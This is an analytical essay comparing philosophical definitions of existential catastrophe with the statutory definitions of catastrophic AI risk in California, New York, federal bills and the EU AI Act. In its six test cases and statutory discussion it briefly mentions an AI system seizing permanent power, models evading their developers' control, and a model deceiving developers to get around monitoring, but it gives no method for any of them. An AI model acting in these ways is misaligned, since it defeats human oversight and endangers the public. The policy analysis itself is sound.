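# Existential Risk and the Legal Definition of AI Catastrophe

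## What existential risk means and what a legal definition is for

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this sense of the term in 2002, and his list of dangers included badly programmed superintelligence. Legislators who regulate advanced AI use a different notion. California's frontier-AI statute of 2025, which covers the companies that train the largest models, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One airliner crash can exceed that casualty threshold. Bostrom and the writers who followed him are concerned with outcomes from which humanity never recovers, and a death toll is at best a rough guide to whether such an outcome has occurred.

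### Two jobs for a definition

A statutory definition determines when legal duties apply. Frontier-AI laws such as California's impose duties on developers, unlike laws that only order a study or state a finding. If a risk or an event meets the definition, the developer has to assess it, publish a plan for it, or report it, and may have to pay a penalty for failing to do so. The definition therefore has to give a yes-or-no answer when the duty falls due, and the company, the regulator and the judge all have to be able to reach the same answer from the same facts.

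Because a breach carries a penalty, a company must also be able to tell beforehand whether its conduct would break the law. American courts refuse to enforce a penal law that leaves ordinary people guessing at what it forbids, although they allow more vagueness when the law regulates business. A public official must then be able to prove the breach. Courts can weigh death certificates and repair bills, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that an event had removed most of the value of the next million years.

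Philosophers define existential catastrophe to rank outcomes. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) treats the discussion as fundamentally evaluative, in that people talk about these events because they would be so bad. If they are as bad as they seem, lowering their probability by even a tiny amount could have a very high expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For this purpose, a definition only has to pick out the events that are bad enough to deserve that kind of attention.

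A philosopher's definition can be vague at the edges without much harm, because nobody incurs a duty when an event meets it. Greaves's definition depends on the loss of "a large fraction" of the value of the future. She would accept 90 percent or 50 percent as the fraction, and she thinks the vagueness is desirable because the concept itself is vague on this point. She also tolerates odd results. Suppose a man helps a stranger across the road, and the small disturbance changes which people later meet and have children, until a century later it has brought about a permanent totalitarian takeover. On a definition by actual consequences, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this arguably a little strange but says it may be right, since it doesn't follow that anyone should have spent a fortune to stop him. A legislature can't be this permissive, because under a statute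 the same result would mean a fine for someone.

### Bostrom's grid and Ord's shorter formula

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and a fatal car crash is a personal, terminal one. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Terminal risks include those that cripple people irreversibly as well as those that kill them, and Bostrom's examples for a single person include a life sentence in prison.

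Bostrom's scheme sets a very high bar for existential risk. A world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan all count as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that the nuclear exchange might be terminal for the cities it hit. The chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, from the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that people who commit genocide want to remove some ways of being human for good, which looks like a permanent constraint on humanity's potential in Bostrom's own terms. The objection is strong against the word "potential", which Bostrom leaves undefined. It is weaker against the grid, which sorts events by whether humanity as a whole can recover, not by how wicked they are.

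Bostrom also defined risk relative to what people know at the time. Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. Legal tests of foreseeability work in much the same way, and this is one of the few points where the philosophical and statutory concepts easily match.

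In a 2013 paper on preventing existential risk as a global priority, Bostrom revised the wording. An existential risk became one that threatens the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or else the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". "Premature" is there for a reason that Greaves spells out: humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only in the heat death of the universe, so extinction as such can't be the catastrophe. The 2013 paper also replaced the four classes of 2002 (which Bostrom had called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) with four that turn on technological maturity, the point at which a civilization has close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve:

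- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives and never gets there, either because it collapses and fails to recover or because progress levels off.
- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there, in a form that is dismally and incurably bad.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

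Only the first class requires anyone to die early.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which covers extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left. He sorts existential catastrophes by the outcome they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world with civilization intact in a terrible form. He calls the last kind unrecoverable dystopia, and it needn't involve a tyrant. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, lists some of his examples of dystopias that people might choose for themselves, such as a world that never notices some great injustice, or one in which people replace themselves with machines that turn out to feel nothing.

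Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. The destruction of humanity's potential need not be total, and a remote chance of recovery may remain, but most of that potential must be gone. Convergence Analysis concludes from this that the permanent loss of a smaller part, however regrettable, is not an existential catastrophe.

### The best reachable future or the expected one

All of this depends on the meaning of "potential", and Ord declines to say exactly how the set of possible futures determines it. The natural reading is that potential is the value of the best future still open to humanity. Lost potential is then the difference in value between the best future humanity could have had and the best it can still reach. On this reading, potential can never rise, because a future that has become impossible stays impossible.

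Five years before *The Precipice*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) described a difficult case in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. A totalitarian regime takes control of the earth, and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems wrong to say that this isn't an existential catastrophe, because everyone has the same reasons to avoid it. But if it is one and humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent and Bostrom's wording no longer fits. Because potential comes in degrees, Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead define an existential catastrophe as any event that wipes out "a large fraction of expected value". Under this definition, one catastrophe occurs when the regime takes over and another if the last hope of escape disappears. They call an actual escape an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden good turn at the end of a fairy tale.

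Greaves uses a version of the same case, with the chance of escape at about 1 percent, to reject the best-future reading outright. An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two readings are. Before the takeover, humanity has an even chance of a future worth 200 units or one worth nothing, so the best reachable future is worth 200 and the expected value is 100. After the takeover, there is a 99 percent chance that the regime lasts until the end, in a future worth 4 units, and a 1 percent chance that people overthrow it and regain their earlier prospects. The best reachable future is still worth 200, so on the best-future reading nothing has been lost. The expected value, however, has fallen from 100 to 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 100 = 4.96, a loss of about 95 percent.

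Greaves has another, odder and possibly stronger argument against the best-future reading. Strictly speaking, no future ever becomes impossible, so potential in this sense never falls. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom. The definition could count only realistic possibilities, but a possibility is realistic because of its probability, and weighing futures by their probability is already close to using expected value.

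Greaves also considers a compromise that Ord mentions in a note, which defines potential as the expected value of the future assuming humanity follows the best possible course of action. This fails because many of the scenarios people fear, such as permanent dictatorship, are catastrophes because humanity will not follow the best course, and the assumption excludes them. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is just expected value, and that it would be less confusing to drop the word. She acknowledges that her arguments are not watertight. They look persuasive for ranking outcomes, and the escape-hatch case is particularly difficult to answer.

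Her own definition can be written as an inequality. Let V be the value of the whole course of the world, and let p be an evaluator's evidential probabilities, meaning the ones that her evidence supports. Let p_C be those probabilities adjusted on the supposition that event C happens, and p_X the same probabilities adjusted on the supposition that humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

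```
E[V, p] − E[V, p_C]  >  α × ( E[V, p] − E[V, p_X] )
```

where α is the large fraction discussed above. The left side is what C costs in expected value. The bracket on the right is the value of having a human future at all. Immediate extinction is therefore the yardstick, and other events qualify by costing nearly as much.

The yardstick assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad, and Greaves acknowledges that some people deny this. On some views in population ethics, death harms the person who dies, but failing to bring future people into existence harms no one. Other philosophers give so much priority to preventing suffering that an empty world may not seem a great loss, and a few point to the harm humans do to other animals. People who hold these views may still regard a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe, but they will need a different yardstick,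 and Greaves does not say what it would be.

The phrase "adjusted on the supposition that C happens" can be read in two ways, and Greaves illustrates the difference with a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and AI technology makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else still has hope. Later, humanity discovers the truth. If one adjusts by ordinary conditioning, as one does on learning a piece of news, the discovery makes permanent rule look nearly certain, expected value collapses, and the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which tracks only what the event would cause. Discovering the lock-in doesn't cause it, so the probability of permanent rule doesn't change, and the catastrophe happens at the takeover, as intuition suggests. The choice of method therefore fixes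 the date of the catastrophe, which anyone who wanted to tie a legal duty to one would need.

Greaves's final wording also restores the requirement of permanence that Cotton-Barratt and Ord had dropped. For her, an existential catastrophe brings about "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She restores permanence because of another invented case, in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which things go back to normal. The loss of expected value could match that of extinction, so the 2015 definition covers the case. Greaves is inclined to leave it out, mainly because nobody thinks it a realistic danger and the definition is more useful if it concentrates on realistic ones.

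She also thinks it reasonable to drop the word "expected" and count what actually happens. The drawback is that no one living through a takeover could know whether it was an existential catastrophe, since that would depend on whether the regime eventually fell. Frontier-AI statutes already work this way. They treat deaths as a fact about the outcome and use the word "risk" to express all the uncertainty.

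### Humans, successors and slow catastrophes

It is also unsettled whose extinction matters. Greaves thinks the best extinction-based definition concerns intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, so humans could evolve into another species, or give way to another kind of being, without a catastrophe. In a footnote she adds that even a takeover by non-sentient AI in which every human dies need not count if the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. In a passage that appears in *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord says "humanity" should also include any new moral agents that humans give rise to. Nobody drafting a criminal or regulatory statute would adopt such broad meanings. For legal purposes, extinction has to mean the death of all human beings, and the philosophers' broader sense is a reason to keep the words "extinction" and "existential"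 apart.

According to *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, writers more often use "existential risk" to mean only human extinction. The paper cites the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example. One US statute also uses the term that way. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise saying "extinction risk" whenever one means extinction, because everyone understands it. They still think extinction is too narrow to be the whole concept. In their example, a regime rules by mass surveillance for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last people starve. The eruption ends the species, but most of what was worth having was lost when the regime took power.

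Most of the formal definitions also use the word "event", and the statutes use "incident". Convergence Analysis notes that an existential catastrophe might be neither sudden nor visible. Ord, writing about climate change, dates the catastrophe to the point when people lock in the disaster, even if the deaths come much later. He also says that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, then something that merely locks in the present state would qualify. He compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer immediately but may be harmed for life. A definition that covers these cases has to include processes as well as events. It would define an existential catastrophe as an event or process that causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential.

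That sentence still contains a value judgement, because someone has to decide which reductions are drastic and what the potential was for. Greaves notes that extinction is the only definition on offer that is purely descriptive, meaning that a person could apply it without deciding what is good. She describes a way to make other definitions more descriptive, by replacing the language of value with a plain account of the cases one believes matter most. The result is narrower and easier to apply, but it builds in its author's beliefs about which dangers are real. A legislator who sets a threshold of 50 deaths is doing the same thing in an extreme form. The number is a measurable proxy for the outcome the law is meant to prevent, and whether it is a good one depends on how well the death count tracks that outcome.

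### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, preprint, October 2026) partly follows this descriptive approach. It distinguishes three endpoints that public debate tends to group together.

- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that kills billions falls short of this as long as anyone survives, and so does the loss of the ability to reproduce, until the last person dies.
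- Irreversible civilizational collapse: humanity loses for good the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization, although people may remain alive. Recovery wouldn't have to bring back today's institutions or technology.
- Permanent human disempowerment: humanity loses for good any meaningful influence over where civilization goes, together with every realistic means of regaining it. People might still be numerous and prosperous.

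The endpoints overlap, but none has to come before another. Extinction could come without a prior collapse, and a society could recover from collapse while remaining disempowered. People can also rely heavily on machines without being disempowered, as long as they can still change the objectives, contest the decisions and revoke the arrangement.

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that permanence needs its own evidence. A society that has failed to recover by some date hasn't thereby shown that it never will, and a low estimated chance of recovery is a statement about uncertainty, which leaves open what will in fact happen. To call a loss permanent, one has to explain why restoration would stay out of reach. They also divide the total probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

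```
P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)
```

E means that at least one of the three endpoints comes about, C is a civilization-scale catastrophe related to AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once that catastrophe has happened. The formula is the multiplication rule of probability, and the authors put no numbers into it, so it is not evidence that any of these events will occur. It is useful for keeping the different cases separate. The second term covers outcomes that arrive without a prior catastrophe, chiefly gradual disempowerment, and anyone who looks only for catastrophes is treating that term as zero.

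The first term resembles what other writers call "catastrophic". In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve that word for harms that affect roughly 10 percent of the world's population across wide regions but still allow eventual recovery, such as the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. They define existential risks as those from which humanity never recovers its full potential. Ten percent of the world is about 800 million people, some 16 million times the Californian figure of 50, so "catastrophic" describes a far larger harm in risk research like theirs than in the statute, even leaving extinction aside.

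The three endpoints would not necessarily all involve mass death. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that extinction and unrecoverable collapse would involve enormous loss of life and economic damage, whereas some totalitarian takeovers could happen with little of either. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that mortality alone cannot measure the severity of an existential outcome, since a healthy population might be permanently powerless and a decimated one might rebuild. They propose a score for human agency from 0 to 1 instead, but admit that it is only shorthand. It has no calibrated scale, and someone still has to judge whose influence matters, and which kinds.

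Their three endpoints also leave out a world that is comfortable and governed by its own people but stuck far below what it could have been. Such a world is not extinct, collapsed or clearly disempowered. Bostrom's permanent stagnation would cover it, and so would Ord's remark about locking in the present state.

### Six cases

We can test a legal definition against these ideas using six cases with fixed facts. In each case, we assume that a frontier AI model contributed materially to what happened, so causation is settled and the only question is whether the definition covers the outcome.

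- Case A: Attackers use an AI model to help carry out an attack that kills 60 people.
- Case B: An engineered pandemic kills every human being.
- Case C: Civilization collapses and half of humanity dies. The survivors rebuild.
- Case D: An AI system, or a small group using one, seizes power over the world and keeps it for good. Few people die.
- Case E: People hand over economic and political decisions to AI systems step by step, until they can no longer take them back.
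- Case F: Humanity lives on in comfort, under arrangements that rule out a far better future.

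## How statutes define catastrophic AI risk

Case A, in which attackers use an AI model to help kill 60 people, is probably the closest of the six cases to what American legislators had in mind, but it doesn't automatically meet the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Senate Bill 53, the statute that other American drafters have copied. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin calls it the first frontier-AI safety legislation in the country in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

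The text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI legislation. A catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- Something that a frontier developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or deploying it, would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the damage and losses to property exceed $1 billion.
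- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it evades the control of its developer or user; or, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

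The act's definition excludes risks from information available in much the same form from a public source, risks from lawful federal government activity, and risks of harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### What each element leaves out

The act defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". Presumably a danger that no one could reasonably have anticipated is not foreseeable and a trivial one is not material, but the act doesn't give a probability at which a risk becomes material. This gap could be more important than the number of deaths for the disasters that concern Greaves, where even a tiny probability matters. If a court treated "material" as a minimum probability, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing everyone might fall outside the law while a one-in-fifty chance of killing 51 people remained covered.

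In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that whether merger talks are material to investors depends on both how probable the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. A judge who read "material" this way in a definition of catastrophic AI risk would include a small chance of an enormous disaster. But the case was about information for shareholders, so its approach may not carry over to AI statutes.

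The phrase "materially contribute" covers cases where the model isn't the only cause of the harm, or even the main one, so a developer has to consider what customers might do with its model. Because the definition also covers storage, the developer has to consider what a thief might do with a stolen copy. The exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A developer therefore can't excuse its chatbot's advice on nerve agents by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

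The definition covers only frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A pandemic that someone designed with a smaller model would fall outside it, whatever the death toll. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that it might then need to legislate again. The chapter that protects whistleblowers uses otherwise the same definition but drops the computing threshold, so an employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

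The casualty threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so 51 serious injuries would meet it even if nobody died. Politicians and lawyers often shorten the rule to "50 deaths". The property threshold covers tangible and intangible property, and the latter presumably includes data and software, but a separate section of the act excludes losses in the value of equity. A model could therefore set off a market crash that erased trillions of dollars from share prices, and none of that loss would count. Lost wages are also hard to describe as damage to property, and neither threshold covers the loss of a vote or of a say in government.

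The single-incident requirement excludes harm that accumulates. Suppose a model gives thousands of people bad medical advice and several hundred of them die at home over two years. The toll is far above 50, but those deaths are hard to call one incident. The same difficulty arises if ten separate groups use the same model to make poisons and each kills ten people. The act doesn't define "incident", so a court would have to decide how closely events must be linked to count as one.

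The list of causes matters most in deciding what counts as a catastrophic risk, as Case A shows. Sixty deaths are enough, and the case assumes that the model contributed materially. If the attackers released a nerve agent that the model taught them to make, the risk of such an attack is a catastrophic risk. If they used the model to plan a truck bombing, the risk doesn't qualify, because a conventional bomb isn't on the weapons list and humans were in charge throughout. The definition also excludes an attack in which hackers direct a model step by step as it disables a hospital network and 60 patients die. The cyberattack clause applies only when no human is meaningfully supervising, and the weapons clause doesn't mention cyber weapons. The bombing or the hospital attack could still qualify if the model had also evaded someone's control, but that clause matters far more for AI takeovers than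 for ordinary attacks.

### How the numbers changed

In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which failed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes an early version whose rules depended on whether a model had a "hazardous capability". A model had one if someone could use it to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage by certain other means, and if doing so would be significantly harder without the model.

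When the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) in August 2024, the bill's key term had become "critical harm". It kept "mass casualties" as the test for deaths without giving a number, so a judge would have had to decide whether Case A's 60 deaths were enough. It also kept the figure of $500 million in damage, which was to rise with inflation each year, and expressly allowed the damage to come from a "series of cyberattacks". Its clause on crimes by models covered any crime in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The clause applied when a model acted with limited human oversight, a looser condition than no meaningful oversight. The list ended with a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. No later American text in this line has a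 similar open-ended category.

Newsom's published reasons for vetoing SB 1047 had little to do with how the bill defined harm. In the parts of his veto message that legislative staff later quoted, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it was not based on empirical evidence. He then convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to carry out some of the group's recommendations.

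Unlike SB 1047, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 specified a number of victims. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in an analysis titled *SB 53* (2025), described a threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The harm had to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability, so ten linked poisonings could have counted together. The dangerous capabilities included assisting in a cyberattack as well as conducting one, which would have covered the hackers in the hospital example.

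By September 2025, the casualty threshold in SB 53 had fallen from 100 to 50, but most of the rest of the definition had become narrower. The final text dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct" and no longer covered assistance in a cyberattack. It also replaced "limited human intervention" with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The draft had covered any serious or violent felony, but the final text names only murder, assault, extortion and theft. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), written for a September 11 hearing, lists the changes Wiener made to answer the bill's opponents, including exemptions for public information, federal activity and equity losses, and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list omits the lower threshold, perhaps because that change favored the bill's supporters.

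The record gives some reason for a high threshold but none for choosing 50. The July analysis explains that the high threshold means "only the most dire situations are captured", but that would be equally true of 200 or 1,000. The September analysis repeats the new figure without defending it, though it explains the listed causes much more fully. The working group had advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee staff accordingly argued that each listed cause used to require expert knowledge. They wrote that a search engine might point someone to a list of deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can guide that person through making one of them.

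The change from 100 to 50 deaths may also matter little. The definition mostly applies before anything has happened, when a company asks what its model might contribute to. A model that can give an attacker the expertise to kill 51 people with a pathogen can almost always help kill 101. Removing human-directed cyberattacks, by contrast, excludes a whole category of danger at any death toll. The list of causes therefore has more effect on what a developer must plan for than the death threshold does, although lawmakers and journalists compare these laws by their thresholds.

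SB 53 has no routine way to revisit the $1 billion figure in its definition of catastrophic risk. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. Unlike SB 1047, the act doesn't adjust its dollar figure for inflation, so the figure's real value will shrink.

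### New York and Congress

New York lawmakers started from a different text, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which they passed in 2025. The version on the New York State Senate website defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people", or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. The harm did not have to come from a single incident, but the developer's use, storage or release of a model had to have "caused or materially enabled" it. The Act listed two causes: weapons of the kinds on California's list, and conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

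Governor Kathy Hochul wanted California's text instead, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. She and Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, then agreed that she would sign the bill as passed and lawmakers would enact a second bill rewriting it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) likewise reported that the rewrite would largely align the law with California's language. For a few months, New York had a signed law with the old definition and an agreement to replace it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), written in December, still listed the thresholds as 100 for New York and 50 for California.

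The second bill repealed and replaced the original article of the law. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new definition, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), uses California's wording on foreseeable and material risk, more than 50 people, $1 billion and a single incident. New York's figure of 50 came out of a bargain about adopting another state's law, so the fact that both states use it is not evidence that two legislatures independently found it to be right.

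In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a federal version, H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, the single-incident requirement and the exclusions, but changes the weapons clause in two ways. It adds help with a "cyber weapon", which would bring at least some human-directed hacking back in. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available", so the test depends on whether the help was already public rather than how advanced it was. A model that supplied one simple but secret step in making a toxin might meet the federal wording but not California's.

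The bill would also displace the state laws it resembles. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says it would bar states from imposing their own new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws in question and describes them as closely related frontier-safety statutes. If Congress passed the bill in this form, a threshold that California's legislature adopted without a recorded reason would become the national threshold.

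The table sets out the main texts, along with the European Union's definition of systemic risk, which works differently.

| Text | Casualties | Dollars | Incident rule | Listed causes | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (August 2024) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million, except for weapons | No general rule; a series of cyberattacks can count | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
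| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Weapons help; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; certain crimes with limited human intervention; evading control | Draft only |
| California SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident | Expert-level weapons help; cyberattack or listed crime without meaningful human oversight; evading control | In force since January 1, 2026 |
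| New York RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | None | Weapons; crimes without meaningful human intervention | Hochul signed it in December 2025 and its replacement in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident | As in SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
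| Federal FRONTIER Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident | Non-public help with weapons, including cyber weapons; otherwise close to SB 53 | House bill of July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | None | None | None | None | In force |

### The European definition

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or can reasonably be expected to harm, people's health, safety or fundamental rights, public security, or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's developer through the companies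 that build products on it.

This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of property damage, and it does not require the harm to come from a single incident. It can cover harm that builds up over years across thousands of separate products, and harm to fundamental rights that involves no deaths or property damage. The hospital hackers and the bad medical advice could also qualify in principle, since both concern safety or public health, but someone would still have to show that the effects were large enough.

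A company can't tell from Article 3(65) alone whether a given danger is a systemic risk, because lawyers could reasonably disagree about when an effect on society as a whole becomes significant. The drafters left the description of the harm open and made the duties depend on the model. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models below that line. A developer can calculate before training begins whether its model will cross the computing threshold.

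The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply, narrows that openness in practice. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Apart from manipulation, the list is close to California's. But signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code doesn't set a threshold of 50 victims for any systemic risk.

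### What the definition triggers

In most of these laws, the definition of catastrophic risk determines what a company has to write about. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer, one whose annual revenue together with its affiliates exceeds $500 million, has to publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does to reduce that risk. When it releases a new model, it has to publish a summary of its assessments. It also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false statements about these risks. None of these duties requires a company to mention a danger outside the definition.

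SB 53 doesn't forbid developers to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish the required documents, fails to report an incident, lies, or doesn't follow its own framework, and the Attorney General can then seek up to $1 million per violation. The July draft required developers to publish their reasons for releasing a model that would pose a catastrophic risk, which implies that such a release could be lawful. The final act dropped that requirement.

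Incident reports cover smaller harms than the plans do. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, to which the 50-person threshold applies. But the term also includes loss of control of a frontier model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if either causes even one death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of stolen weights and lost control whether or not anyone was hurt.

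Earlier bills did prohibit releasing some models. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut the model down completely. The RAISE Act as passed had a similar ban, as the law firm Hunton explains in *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The act's penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York's ban was removed when the act was rewritten.

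The FRONTIER Act comes closest to restoring one. It would define acceptable risk mitigation by weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A model that creates a foreseeable danger today arguably poses a present risk, even if the disaster is years away. That reading would leave "imminent" with almost no meaning, so a court might well resist it. The Secretary's provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final orders after 90, so keeping a dangerous model off the market would require a new written finding about every three months.

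## Where law already names extinction

None of the definitions that set developers' duties mentions human extinction, but the federal Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act does. The Act became law on December 23, 2022, as part of the annual defense authorization, and its definitions are in the *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code. Under its definition, an "existential risk" is the possibility of an outcome that "would result in human extinction", but the Act makes little use of the term.

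The Act defines global catastrophic risk separately, as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An engineered pandemic that kills everyone (Case B) is an existential risk, and a collapse from which half of humanity recovers (Case C) is a global catastrophic risk. Neither definition sets a threshold for deaths or monetary damage, or requires the harm to come from a single incident. The Act also lists examples of "global catastrophic and existential threats": severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". The list doesn't name AI, but emerging technologies plainly include it.

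Congress included extinction from Bostrom's concept but left out the permanent loss of potential. If an AI system permanently seized power and few people died (Case D), the outcome would not be an existential risk under the Act, but it could be a global catastrophic risk, since a permanent takeover would presumably set civilization back. The comfortable world that can never become much better (Case F) fits neither definition, because nothing in it has been harmed or set back.

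The narrower wording is easier to apply because nobody has to judge the value of humanity's potential. But Congress left out Bostrom's later qualifier, "premature", so without a time limit the definition covers an extinction that is certain to happen eventually. This causes little trouble in practice because the Act calls for estimates covering the next 30 years.

### How the Senate's version differed

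Senator Rob Portman introduced the Senate bill, S. 4488, in June 2022 with Senators Gary Peters, John Cornyn and Maggie Hassan. The committee's December version of the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) had the wording on existential risk that became law, but its other two definitions were stronger than the enacted ones.

| Term | Senate bill, December 2022 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
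| Existential risk | "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" | The same |
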